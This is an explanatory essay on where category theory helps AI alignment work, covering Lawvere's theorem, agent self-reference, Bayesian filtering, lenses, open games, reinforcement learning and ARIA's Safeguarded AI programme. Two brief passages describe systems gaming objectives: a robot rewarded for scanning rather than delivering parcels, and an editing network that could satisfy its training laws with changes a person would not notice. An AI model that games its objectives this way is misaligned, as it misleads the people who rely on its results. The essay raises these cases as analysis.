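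The adjunction that leads to Lawvere's theorem is currying. Suppose a haulier's price depends on the city and the day. You can store the prices as a table with two inputs, or as a rule that takes a city and returns a list of prices by day. With two cities, three days and ten possible prices, there are 10⁶ tables. There are 10³ possible lists, so there are also 10³ × 10³ = 10⁶ rules that assign a list to each city.

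*P*^*D* denotes the set of all functions from *D* to *P*. Currying is the correspondence between functions from *A* × *D* to *P* and functions from *A* to *P*^*D*. Pairing with *D* is therefore left adjoint to forming functions from *D*. A category is cartesian closed if it has products, this adjunction for each of its objects, and a terminal object, which is an object with exactly one arrow to it from every object. In the category of sets, any set with one member is terminal.

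### The theorem and its proof

For sets, Lawvere's theorem concerns a function *e* that assigns to each member of *A* a function from *A* to *B*. If every function from *A* to *B* is assigned to at least one member of *A*, then every function *f* from *B* to *B* has a fixed point, a member *b* of *B* with *f*(*b*) = *b*.

To prove this, undo the currying and picture *e* as a table with one row and one column for each member of *A*. The entry in row *x* and column *y* is *e*(*x*)(*y*). Take the entries on the diagonal and apply *f* to each one. This defines a function *g* from *A* to *B*:

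*g*(*x*) = *f*(*e*(*x*)(*x*)).

Every function from *A* to *B* is a row of the table, so *g* is some row *a*. Where this row crosses the diagonal, the entry is *e*(*a*)(*a*). Since the row is *g*, the entry is also *g*(*a*), which is *f*(*e*(*a*)(*a*)). So *f* leaves *e*(*a*)(*a*) unchanged, which completes the proof.

Bauer and Hanson (2024) give this proof in two lines in *The Countable Reals*. In other cartesian closed categories, "every function appears" must be translated carefully. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* requires every point of *B*^*A* to come from a point of *A*, where a point is an arrow from the terminal object.

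For ordinary sets, the condition holds only if *B* has exactly one member. If *B* had two or more, the function that sends one member *b* to another member *c*, and everything else to *b*, would have no fixed point. The theorem is therefore most useful in reverse. If some function from *B* to *B* has no fixed point, then no list indexed by *A* contains all the functions from *A* to *B*.

### Cantor's theorem and the halting problem

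Let *B* consist of "yes" and "no", and let *f* swap them, so that *f* has no fixed point. A function from *A* to *B* picks out a subset of *A*, the members it sends to "yes". By Lawvere's theorem, no list indexed by *A* contains every subset of *A*. This is Cantor's theorem, which implies that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers.

A table for a set with three members shows how the proof finds a missing subset.

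| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |

The diagonal is yes, no, yes. Swapping each answer gives no, yes, no, which differs from row 1 in column 1, from row 2 in column 2 and from row 3 in column 3.

The halting problem takes an extra step, because some programs never finish and so leave gaps in the table. The table has a row for each program and a column for each input, and the inputs are the program texts themselves. If a program *H* could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input, we could fill the gaps. When *H* predicts that the program stops, we run it and write "yes" if it outputs yes and "no" otherwise. When *H* predicts that it never stops, we write "no".

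A computer could then work out any entry in the table. Every yes-or-no function that a program can compute for every input would appear as a row. The swapped diagonal would be one of these functions, since a computer could find the entry for a program run on its own text and reverse it. By the argument in Lawvere's proof, swapping yes and no would then have a fixed point. The swap has no fixed point, so *H* can't exist.

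Here "function" means "function that a program can always compute", so this is the same proof in a different category. The proof doesn't require the category to contain *B*^*A* as an object, because the table with two inputs is enough. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) reduces the assumptions further and covers some diagonal arguments that Lawvere's version doesn't. It also lists Russell's paradox, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable among the known special cases.

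A student can learn each of these results without Lawvere's theorem, and most do. The general version gives them a quick first test for any new definition that seems to let agents describe all functions on agents. If some function on the outputs has no fixed point, the definition is impossible.

### Agents that observe agents

Alignment theorists often study agents that reason about themselves, their copies, or other agents that reason about them. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, Garrabrant finds the diagonal pattern in the Löbian obstacle to self-trust and in programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, both of which depend on Löb's theorem. His sequence *Fixed Points* has about 30 exercises on topology, diagonalization and iteration, followed by examples of research in agent foundations.

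One of these examples is a problem that Garrabrant posed in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017). An agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions, possibly at random. Its policy is a function that maps each agent it might observe to a number between 0 and 1, the probability of taking the first action. Garrabrant wanted small changes in the observed agent to cause only small changes in this probability, so policies must be continuous. He also wanted an agent's policy to change only slightly when the agent changes slightly, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent.

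In symbols, he asked for a topological space *X* with a continuous map from *X* onto [0,1]^*X*, the space of continuous functions from *X* to the interval [0,1]. This is called the converse Lawvere problem because a solution would satisfy the condition of Lawvere's theorem.

Cantor's argument doesn't rule this out, although many people at first think it does. The argument needs a function from the outputs to themselves that has no fixed point, and every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has one. The graph of such a function runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the outputs formed a circle instead, the space *X* would be impossible, because a rotation can move every point of a circle.

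Garrabrant's second reason for asking was that finding *X* would partly unify two families of fixed-point theorems. Game theorists use Brouwer's theorem and its relatives to prove that Nash equilibria exist, while logicians use diagonal arguments like Lawvere's. If *X* existed, the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem would follow from Lawvere's.

He had first asked for something stronger, a one-to-one match between agents and policies that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible, because Lawvere's construction would then give a continuous way to choose a fixed point of each function, and no such way exists. For example, if a function adds a small number *t* to its input and cuts off the result at 0 and 1, its only fixed point is 1 when *t* is positive and 0 when *t* is negative. As *t* passes through zero, the function changes smoothly but the fixed point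 jumps between 0 and 1.

The continuity requirement is also open to criticism. A reader pointed out that agents of this kind can't play matching pennies perfectly. In that game, one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other. If the opponent's chance of heads rises from 49% to 51%, the best response jumps from always tails to always heads.

### Three partial answers

*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) argues that the answer to Garrabrant's exact question is no. The proof is short and draws on advanced set theory and logic, and nobody seems to have published a check of it. The paper also gives a workaround that uses two topologies on the same set, so two agents can be close in one topology but not in the other. Its agents are bit strings of uncountable length, which makes them hard to interpret as AI systems.

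*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) replaces continuity with computability. A reflective oracle answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A deterministic oracle would be wrong either way. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. Swapping yes and no has no fixed point, but the map from *p* to 1 − *p* has one at 0.5.

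With such an oracle, a single computable map from programs to policies reaches every policy computable with the oracle. The essay calls this an answer "in spirit", and for a theory of agents it may be more useful than a topological answer, since agents are programs. As the essay acknowledges, it doesn't give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the proof that reflective oracles exist already uses a generalization of that theorem.

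Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's in another way. They construct a topos, a category in which people can do much of ordinary mathematics with a weaker logic. In their topos, the whole numbers map onto all functions from the whole numbers to [0,1], and Brouwer's theorem follows in a few lines. But they have to give up the principle that every statement is either true or false, and even the real numbers can be put in a list there. Their paper isn't about agents, and it doesn't settle questions about ordinary topological spaces. Still, the map has the form Garrabrant wanted, with whole numbers in the role of agents.

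Category theory was a source of ideas here, because the problem comes from reading Lawvere's condition in a new category. People mostly needed topology, set theory and the theory of computation to get the partial answers.

### Bayesian filtering as an adjunction

The best example of a general adjunction in work on agents comes from Nathaniel Virgo, who studies what it means for a machine to hold beliefs. It concerns Bayesian filtering, the task of tracking something that changes out of sight.

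Suppose a lorry's refrigeration unit is either working or faulty, and the depot can't see which. Every hour, the unit sends a warning with probability 80% if faulty and 10% if working. A working unit then has a 10% chance of breaking down before the next hour, while a faulty one stays faulty. If the depot starts with a 20% chance of a fault and receives a warning, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 67%. The possibility of a new breakdown then raises it to 70% for the next hour. Without a warning, the chance falls to 5%, then rises to about 15% once a new breakdown is taken into account.

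The unit changes at random, but the depot updates its belief by a fixed rule, so a belief of 20% followed by a warning always becomes 70%. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) uses one category for machines whose hidden states may change at random and another for unifilar machines, whose next state depends only on the current state, the input and the output.

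One functor turns each unifilar machine into an ordinary machine by dropping the requirement that its updates not be random. A second functor, in the other direction, turns a machine with hidden states into its ideal observer, whose states are beliefs about those hidden states and change by Bayes' rule. Virgo proves that the second functor is right adjoint to the first.

The adjunction relates two kinds of arrow for a device that is supposed to track the refrigeration unit. One kind interprets each state of the device as a probability distribution over the unit's hidden states, in a way that fits how the unit behaves. The other kind maps the device's states to those of the ideal observer, so that updating the device and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then updating. Each interpretation corresponds to exactly one such map.

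Real devices rarely store a whole probability distribution. To learn the bias of a coin, a device can count heads and tails, because those two numbers determine the right distribution if the initial beliefs have a suitable form, which statisticians call a conjugate prior. Similarly, a Kalman filter tracking a lorry's position and speed needs only five numbers: two averages, two variances and a covariance. Virgo shows that the Kalman filter and conjugate priors both come from maps into an ideal observer.

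In the usual account, engineers derive an update formula for each filter and check that it is correct. Virgo adds a single condition for correctness, and one proof covers both finite systems and many continuous ones. The condition doesn't mention what the designer intended, so a theorist can apply it to any machine and ask whether its states could count as beliefs. This does more than restate known formulas, although it doesn't produce a better filter.

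The condition is also exact, which limits its use. If the depot's software rounds beliefs to the nearest 10%, it fails the test, because after an hour without a warning it stores 10% when the right figure is about 15%. A trained neural network would probably fail too, even if it tracked the world very well. Alignment theorists would need a version that measures how far a machine is from an ideal observer.

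A machine can also have more than one interpretation. After three heads and one tail, someone who began by considering all biases equally likely should expect heads next with probability 67%, while someone who began with a mild preference for fair coins might say 63%. The same two counters can represent both people's beliefs, so the counters alone don't decide between these interpretations. Virgo's machines make predictions as well as updates, and knowing the device's predictions would decide between them.

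### What to learn early

Galois connections and Lawvere's theorem probably take five to ten hours to learn, including working through small tables by hand. A student who plans to take a logic course should learn them at about the same time, because the course will use the diagonal argument repeatedly. Garrabrant's exercises might take another thirty hours or more, and many of them teach topology rather than category theory.

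General adjunctions take much longer to learn than their definition suggests. Someone who knows only Galois connections has never had to check that the correspondence between arrows is natural, because in an order it always is. Most standard examples come from algebra, which is one reason teachers recommend learning some algebra first.

In return, the student mainly gets general theorems, such as the theorem that right adjoints preserve products. Applied to currying, it means that a list of prices and delivery times by day contains the same information as a list of prices by day and a list of times by day. This is obvious for sets, but the theorem also covers categories where nobody can check it by looking at members. Few problems in alignment theory have needed that generality so far.

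Virgo's paper requires general adjunctions as well as Markov categories. Someone who has spent thirty hours on string diagrams for probability could probably follow its main proof after another ten or twenty hours on adjunctions. It makes sense to study adjunctions when such a paper becomes relevant, using its machines as the first examples.

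## Lenses for processes that send information back

A lens is a pair of maps that run in opposite directions, like reading an entry in a database and writing a new value back. Programmers use lenses to edit data. Category theorists use a more general version to describe neural networks, games and learning agents, all of which produce an output and then adjust to the feedback. The definition takes an afternoon to learn, so a newcomer's decision depends on what it adds to the algorithms it describes.

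### Get and put

A lens is a pair of functions, *get* and *put*. Suppose a freight company's record of each delivery includes the customer's address. *Get* takes a record and returns the address. *Put* takes a record and a new address, and returns a record with the new address and everything else unchanged.

Programmers usually want a lens to obey two laws. If you put an address into a record and then get the address, you should see the one you put in. If you get the address and put it straight back, the record should stay the same. A put function that also erased the delivery date would break the second law.

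Lenses are useful because they compose. One lens might get the address from a delivery record and put a new one in, and another might do the same for the postcode in an address. To correct the postcode in a delivery record, you get the address, put the new postcode into it, and put the corrected address back into the record. A programmer can write this pattern once and use it for any nested data.

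Lenses of this kind come from database theory, and *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) traces them to a 2007 paper. There is no standard general definition, but the one in Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, is common. A lens from (*A*, *A′*) to (*B*, *B′*) consists of a forward map and a backward map:

*f*: *A* → *B* and *f′*: *A* × *B′* → *A′*.

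The primes mark what travels backwards, not derivatives. For get and put, *A* and *A′* are both the set of records, and *B* and *B′* are both the set of addresses. In general the types can differ, so the two laws may not make sense. Morphisms between Cartesian frames also have a forward and a backward function, but their backward function doesn't use the forward input.

If (*g*, *g′*) is a lens from (*B*, *B′*) to (*C*, *C′*), the composite lens has these two maps:

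forward: *a* ↦ *g*(*f*(*a*))

backward: (*a*, *c′*) ↦ *f′*(*a*, *g′*(*f*(*a*), *c′*)).

The backward formula gives the steps for correcting a postcode, where *a* is the record, *f*(*a*) is its address and *c′* is the new postcode.

### Backpropagation

Suppose a neural network computes *f*(*x*) = 3*x* and then *g*(*y*) = *y*². To train it, an engineer needs to know how much a small change in the input would change the output. The slope of *f* is 3, so its backward map is *f′*(*x*, *b*) = 3*b*. The slope of *g* at *y* is 2*y*, so its backward map is *g′*(*y*, *c*) = 2*yc*.

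From *x* = 2, the forward pass gives 6 and then 36. The backward pass starts at the output with 1. Going back through *g* gives 2 × 6 × 1 = 12, and going back through *f* gives 3 × 12 = 36.

| Place in the network | Forward value | Backward value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 36 |
| Between *f* and *g* | 6 | 12 |
| Output | 36 | 1 |

Raising the input by 0.01 therefore raises the output by about 0.36. (The two 36s are a coincidence.) The backward map of *g* needed the value 6 from the forward pass, which is why a backward map takes both *A* and *B′* as inputs.

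This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, and it is just the chain rule from calculus. The whole network computes 9*x*², which has slope 18*x*, or 36 at *x* = 2.

In a real network, the 3 would be a weight that training can change. The backward map then also returns a slope for the weight, here 2 × 12 = 24. To make the output smaller, the engineer can lower the weight by 0.01 times this slope, to 2.76, which reduces the output to about 30.5. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) describes training with lenses that have such parameters, and comes with a Python implementation. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) interprets the forward flow as predictions and the backward flow as corrections.

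This description adds little for an engineer whose software already computes gradients. The CyberCat Institute is a non-profit for "categorical cybernetics", the study of processes that have parameters and run in both directions. Even these enthusiasts concede, in a post on string diagrams for deep learning, that diagrams of backpropagation add little, because engineers' tools already handle it (CyberCat Institute, 2025). The general definition is more useful when a process sends back something other than a gradient.

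### Payoffs in games

Game theorists normally analyse a game as a whole. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) builds games out of parts called open games.

Suppose a haulier offers to carry a load at a high or a low price, and a shipper sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. At the high price the haulier gains 8 and the shipper 2. At the low price each gains 5. If the shipper refuses, neither gains anything.

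Moves travel forward from the haulier to the shipper, and payoffs travel back. We find the haulier's best price by fixing the shipper's strategy, playing out the rest of the game from each price, and passing the payoff back. If the shipper accepts any offer, the high price is best because it brings the haulier 8, while the low price brings 5. The low price is best if the shipper accepts only that price, since the high price then brings 0.

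An open game is a family of lenses, one for each combination of strategies, plus a rule that identifies the best responses in every environment where the game might be placed. An environment is a way in which payoffs could depend on moves. Ghani and colleagues make the rule cover every environment because a good move in part of a game may be a bad move in the whole. With such a rule for each part, nobody has to analyse the part again when it joins a larger game.

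Ghani and colleagues proved that open games built this way have the same Nash equilibria as the ordinary games they represent. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of the haulier's game, the haulier offers the low price because the shipper would refuse the high one. The threat to refuse isn't credible, since a shipper who received the high offer would prefer 2 to nothing. Economists often exclude such cases by requiring good play after every possible move. Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is weaker than this.

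The theorem mainly gives a new way to derive known equilibria. Jeremy Gibbons noticed the connection to lenses only after open games had been developed. The connection did tidy the theory, because the formula for passing payoffs back through two games in a row, which Ghani and colleagues describe as hard to understand intuitively, turned out to be the composition rule for lenses. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) mentions a later extension to Bayesian games, where players have private information.

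The clearest benefit has been software. The CyberCat Institute (2025) reports that its researchers turned their Open Game Engine into a company, 20squares, in 2023, and that the company is profitable. They have also shown how to use the engine on a simplified protocol for staking on the Ethereum blockchain, in which people lock up money to help run the network. This is a better outcome than Hedges's own earlier doubts about applying open games suggested.

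### Beliefs about hidden causes

In Bayesian lenses, the backward map updates a belief. In the earlier example, one sensor reads another sensor's display, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the coin now lands heads 80% of the time and the second display shows tails, the backward map gives the updated probability that the coin landed heads.

You can treat the two sensors as a single sensor that is right 82% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives 0.8 × 0.18 divided by (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82), or about 47%.

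You can also go back one sensor at a time. Before anyone looks, the first display has a 74% chance of showing heads. Seeing tails on the second display reduces this to about 24%. The coin landed heads with probability 97% if the first display shows heads, and 31% if it shows tails. Averaging these with weights of 24% and 76% gives 47% again.

The 74% comes from the forward pass, like the 6 in the backpropagation example. Someone who skipped that step and assumed a 50% chance that the first display showed heads would get 37%.

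Smithe (2020) proved in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* that the two methods agree, except possibly after observations with probability zero. His proof composes the reversed processes by the rule for lenses and covers both discrete and continuous variables. Statisticians have long worked backwards along chains like this one, so the calculation isn't new, but the general theorem is a real result, and lenses helped lead to it. Smithe credits Hedges with noticing that Bayesian updating has the form of a lens.

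Bayesian lenses satisfy the laws for get and put only weakly, which Smithe considers desirable. A database returns exactly what you put in, but after the update above, a fresh pair of readings of the same coin has only about a 52% chance of ending in tails. Someone with uncertain beliefs should expect such differences.

The theorem assumes exact updates, which often require too much computation to be practical. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) also defines approximate Bayesian lenses, and Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), uses the theorem as a basis for models of inference at several levels. Smithe has since worked on software tools for approximate inference at VERSES, an AI company. The theorem doesn't cover how errors in the parts affect the whole, which an alignment theorist would want to know.

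### Value estimates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Suppose a delivery robot always goes from room A to room B to room C, where it earns 10 and stops. Its designers count a reward as worth 10% less for each step of delay. To find the value of being in each room, they can start by guessing zero for every room, then repeatedly replace each room's value with the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the current value of the next room. After one round, B is worth 10 and A is still worth 0. After two, A is worth 9, and further rounds change nothing.

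Each round is a lens. The forward map takes the robot to its next room. The backward map takes the value of that room, multiplies it by 0.9 and adds the reward. Composing two copies of the lens gives a two-step lookahead.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) work this out in general in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, with examples of a robot on a grid, a pendulum balanced on a cart, and a person deciding how much to save. They use optics, a generalisation of lenses in which the forward part passes the backward part a memory instead of the whole input. Optics let them combine random moves with average payoffs. They say the idea dates from about 2016 but was "quite uninteresting" until they knew how to include randomness.

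Hedges had already tested it in software. In 2019 he and Wolfram Barfuss used open games to program a model of emissions cuts and climate collapse, and checked the new program against Barfuss's existing one.

*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) extends the description to several families of algorithms. Suppose the robot gets stuck in room B for an extra step on one run. A Monte Carlo method waits for the run to end and uses the reward the robot received, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 from room A. A temporal difference method updates after a single step, using the current estimate for B, and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. Dynamic programming doesn't need a run, because it assumes a perfect model of the rooms. In the paper's framework, much of the difference between these methods is in what the backward map receives.

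This unification is incomplete. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto define the central update operation by example rather than in general, and they set aside when the estimates converge. A safety engineer would care a great deal about convergence, because an agent whose estimates never settle could keep changing its behaviour.

### The invariant-preferences proposal

This group's only direct proposal for alignment appears to be the CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a blog post Hedges wrote in March 2024. Engineers already build some guarantees into a network's design. For example, shifting the picture given to a convolutional network, a standard kind for images, shifts the output of its filters, whatever they have learned. When Hedges wrote the post, Bruno Gavranović and colleagues had just published a paper that used category theory to generalise such guarantees.

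Hedges proposed to do the same for preferences. He imagined network designs that come with a proof that the trained system will act on preferences its designer chose, no matter what it learns. Such a design would be the first of several layers of defence, alongside supervising the system and interpreting what goes on inside it.

The post is a pitch, with no definition of such a design and no theorem. Hedges wanted to start by studying how the preferences that an agent's actions optimise relate to the loss that training optimises. He suspected that preferences would need different mathematics from the guarantee about shifted pictures, because preferences concern a network's outputs rather than its inputs.

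Hedges also identified the main weakness, which is that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world the agent acts on. A robot with a fixed preference for keeping the fire exit clear could block the exit without violating that preference if it believed the exit was on the other side of the building. Hedges hoped that researchers could learn to train world models with provable accuracy, but that may be at least as hard as the original problem.

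The project had no funding when Hedges wrote the post, and there is no sign of a published follow-up. A year later, the post was still the latest entry in the CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'AI safety'*. The institute has since published posts about a programming language in which every program is an optic. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists Hedges among the people at Glaive, a Glasgow non-profit that receives money from ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI. Glaive was reportedly designing programming languages and type theories. Hedges therefore found work in AI safety, but apparently on a different project.

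Baez also describes what happened at Symbolica, the company associated with the paper that inspired the pitch. Symbolica raised another $30 million after an investor liked the paper's direction, and hired several category theorists. Its founder was never fully convinced by category theory, and later fired some of the theorists.

### Known algorithms in a new form

Most of the algorithms in this research existed before anyone described them as lenses. The general description does not yet seem to have helped anyone build a network that trains better or an agent that behaves more safely, and a critic can fairly ask for such an example.

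Lenses may offer only limited help with safety, because a correct backward pass transmits a bad objective as accurately as a good one. If the delivery robot's designers reward it for scanning parcels when they want it to deliver them, the lens will correctly compute the value of scanning.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto regard the number of algorithms that fit their framework as strong evidence that it is natural. But the definition of a lens is very broad, since any forward and backward maps of the right types qualify. The fit would be stronger evidence if the framework also ruled something out or predicted an algorithm that people later found useful. It may yet do this for systems with many learning agents, where they expect composition to help most.

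Software is a stronger reply. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Baez suggests that programs built on general mathematics are more flexible and easier to verify, though he has no idea whether the Safeguarded AI programme will succeed. In *Learning Diagrams* (2025), Lary, Samuelson and colleagues built a library that turns an engineer's drawing of how several models should agree into a loss function for training them. They used it for known methods, such as training one network to imitate another. The library may save engineers time and make mistakes easier to see, but that doesn't by itself make a model safer.

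The institute's post on string diagrams is more original in using the laws of get and put as training objectives. In its example, get takes a photograph of a face and returns whether the person is smiling, and put adds or removes the smile. The network is trained to satisfy the two laws and to restore the original photograph when someone undoes an edit. It learned to change the smile gradually, although the faces in its training data were labelled only as smiling or not.

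Here the theory of lenses suggested something to build. The post offers pictures as evidence but doesn't compare the method with other ways of editing faces. The laws also leave a gap that matters for safety. The first law only requires that the network's get function output "smile" after the edit, so put could satisfy it with a change that produces this output but that a person wouldn't notice.

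### What three kinds of learner gain

A functional programmer probably gains the most for the time spent. Many already use get and put, so learning the general definition might take them five hours, and it applies to everyday problems. For example, if a program turns a text file into structured data and later finds an error in the data, a lens can carry the error back to the right place in the file. The institute has published a worked example of this. A programmer who enjoys this work could also help build the languages that Hedges and his colleagues are designing.

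A machine-learning engineer should spend only an hour or two on the backpropagation example, because their tools already apply the chain rule correctly. The exceptions are engineers who write software for computing gradients or want to combine gradients with another kind of feedback. Someone moving into alignment theory would do better to spend the next thirty hours studying learning theory.

For a game theorist, the answer depends on the size of the games. Someone studying a two-player game on paper can find its equilibria without lenses, but someone modelling markets or protocols with many repeated parts could save a lot of work by building each part once. Thirty hours might be enough to try the Open Game Engine on a real problem. In *AI of Theseus*, Zargham and Hedges propose similar tools for people who design institutions to govern AI while human values change. They want these designers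 to be able to experiment without learning the mathematics. If that works, only the people who build the tools would need to study lenses in depth.

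## Which research programmes and which people need more

Safeguarded AI employs many of the category theorists who work on AI safety, but even there, how much category theory people need varies widely from job to job. Some people have to invent new categorical structures, while others write software or check assumptions and may never need the theory.

### Certificates for batteries

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI to build open-source tools that AI agents can use to model a system and prove that it meets a specification. The theory teams have to define languages for these models and proofs. A world-model describes the system and its surroundings. A specification states which behaviour is acceptable. For example, it might limit how much more likely a blackout can be when the AI is in control than when the AI does nothing. A certificate is evidence that the system meets the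 specification, assuming the world-model is right.

Suppose a delivery robot's battery has temperature levels from 0 to 4. At level 0 the battery has cooled and the run ends, and at level 4 it catches fire. At the levels in between, the temperature falls by one level with probability 0.9 and otherwise rises by one.

We can give levels 0 to 4 the scores 1/6561, 1/729, 1/81, 1/9 and 1. From each middle level, the average score after the next step equals the current score. From level 1, for instance, it is 0.9 × 1/6561 + 0.1 × 1/81 = 1/729. The average therefore never rises during a run. Since a fire scores 1, a run that starts at level 1 ends in a fire with probability at most 1/729. The exact probability is 1/820, so the certificate gives a good bound.

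Anyone can check these scores with a few lines of arithmetic. Finding suitable scores for a power grid controlled by a neural network could be extremely hard, so ARIA wants AI to search for them and a small, trusted program to check them. Probability theorists call such a score a supermartingale, and they don't need category theory to use one.

Category theory becomes relevant when systems are joined. If a robot has two such batteries that don't affect each other, adding their scores gives a certificate for the pair, with a bound of 2/729. But suppose one battery's heat, when it reaches level 3, doubles the other's chance of warming up from 0.1 to 0.2. If the second battery is at level 1, its average next score is then 17/6561, almost twice its current score, so the certificate fails. The proof for each battery must now include an assumption about the other, and someone has to show that the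 two assumptions hold together. Category theorists in the programme want general rules for this, so that engineers don't have to start again for each new combination of parts.

Real systems also have parts that need different kinds of model. A power grid has continuous voltages, switches that are on or off, and random demand. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the programme she directs, that building the tools around any single modelling language would limit their uses. She wants a common framework in which people can express and combine many such languages, and is betting on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" to provide it. At its most ambitious, the framework would do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model did for databases.

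If that comparison holds, most users won't need category theory, just as most people who query a database have never studied the relational model. The people who design the foundation will need a great deal of it. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the framework at the centre of that foundation. The framework uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. Roughly, one kind joins systems and the other translates between their interfaces. One of the paper's detailed examples uses lenses to join simple machines whose output depends only on their current state. Someone who has spent an afternoon on lenses could follow the idea of that example but would need years of further study to extend the theory.

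Some of the theoretical work is less new. In a comment on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Matteo Capucci described the programme as next-generation control theory. He wrote that much of the category theorists' work is putting existing things together, and that the innovation is mostly in doing it all at once.

### Safeguarded AI at the end of 2026

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Nine have a term from category theory in their titles, such as "categorical", "monoidal" or "profunctors". At least one more, on Petri nets, which model a system as tokens moving between places, also planned to use category theory. Other teams work on probabilistic model checking, communication protocols or supermartingales. Category theory is the largest theme, but a theorist could join some of these teams without knowing much of it.

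Fifteen of the projects are active and seven have closed. Seven of the nine with categorical titles are active. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety and one by the Glasgow non-profit Glaive on a programming language for category theory. A project may have closed because its contract ended, so these numbers don't show which approaches ARIA considers successful.

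An active project may also have little to do with the main toolkit. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), John Baez reported that the programme had recently cut off all but a few theory teams from the main project and let those teams do whatever they wanted. He said the main project would focus on software for programming with categorical concepts, Libkind and Myers's framework, and example applications. He was watching from outside and apologised in advance for any errors. Several of the theorists were supposed to write a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026, but no finished version seems to have appeared.

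The rapid progress of AI was the main reason for another large change. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop machine-learning systems that could use the new tools, but it cancelled this plan and moved the money to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications, such as energy networks, and made cybersecurity the main area for demonstrations.

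By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools, including theory, which matters to anyone studying category theory in the hope of getting a grant. ARIA's *Funded projects* still advertised rolling funding later in the year, but for building and verifying security-critical software components. Applicants for that money mainly need to know formal verification and security. A newcomer who started now and took two years to reach research competence in category theory would be ready about a year after the programme is due to finish, at the end of 2027.

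Engineers may be able to start much sooner. The Topos Institute, whose British branch works on the programme, makes a modelling tool called CatColab. The institute's *Call for 2026 Summer Research Associates* (2025) did not require engineers applying to work on CatColab to know any category theory, although the ideal candidate would have some familiarity with it. The institute wanted people who had built a production-quality web application, preferably in Rust or TypeScript.

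There may also be more work for people who check what a proof assumes. Ammann expects AI agents to produce most of the proofs, while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. As with the merged haulage firms, a reviewer needs to know the system itself to ask questions such as whether heat can pass from one battery to the other.

### What Kosoy's reading list includes

The learning-theoretic agenda requires more mathematics than most alignment research, but category theory is only a small part of that mathematics. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* begins with eight books of general background on subjects such as computational complexity, probability, information theory and game theory. One is *Categories for the Working Mathematician*, a standard graduate textbook by Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory. Kosoy particularly recommends parts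 I, III, IV and VI.

Part I introduces categories, functors and natural transformations. Part III covers universal properties and limits, which generalise the definition of a product. Part IV covers adjunctions, and Part VI monads.

A monad is a functor from a category to itself, together with two natural transformations that obey certain laws. In an example from probability, the functor turns a set of outcomes into the set of probability distributions over them. One transformation turns each outcome into a distribution that gives it probability 1. The other flattens a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a model that predicts a 10% chance of rain and 30% confident in a model that predicts a 60% chance. Flattening gives a 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, or 25%, chance of rain.

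Monads may be on the list partly because of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents that can't settle on a single probability distribution. Such an agent uses a set of distributions it considers possible, called a credal set, and judges each action by its worst case across that set.

For example, suppose a haulier thinks the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. An open lorry earns 10 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains, while a covered lorry earns 2 in any weather. The open lorry's expected earnings range from 6 down to 0, so an infra-Bayesian haulier chooses the covered one. An ordinary Bayesian who put the chance of rain at 35% would expect the open lorry to earn 3 and would choose it. A theory of infra-Bayesian agents needs a way to flatten uncertainty about credal sets too, and the definition of a monad specifies the laws this flattening should obey.

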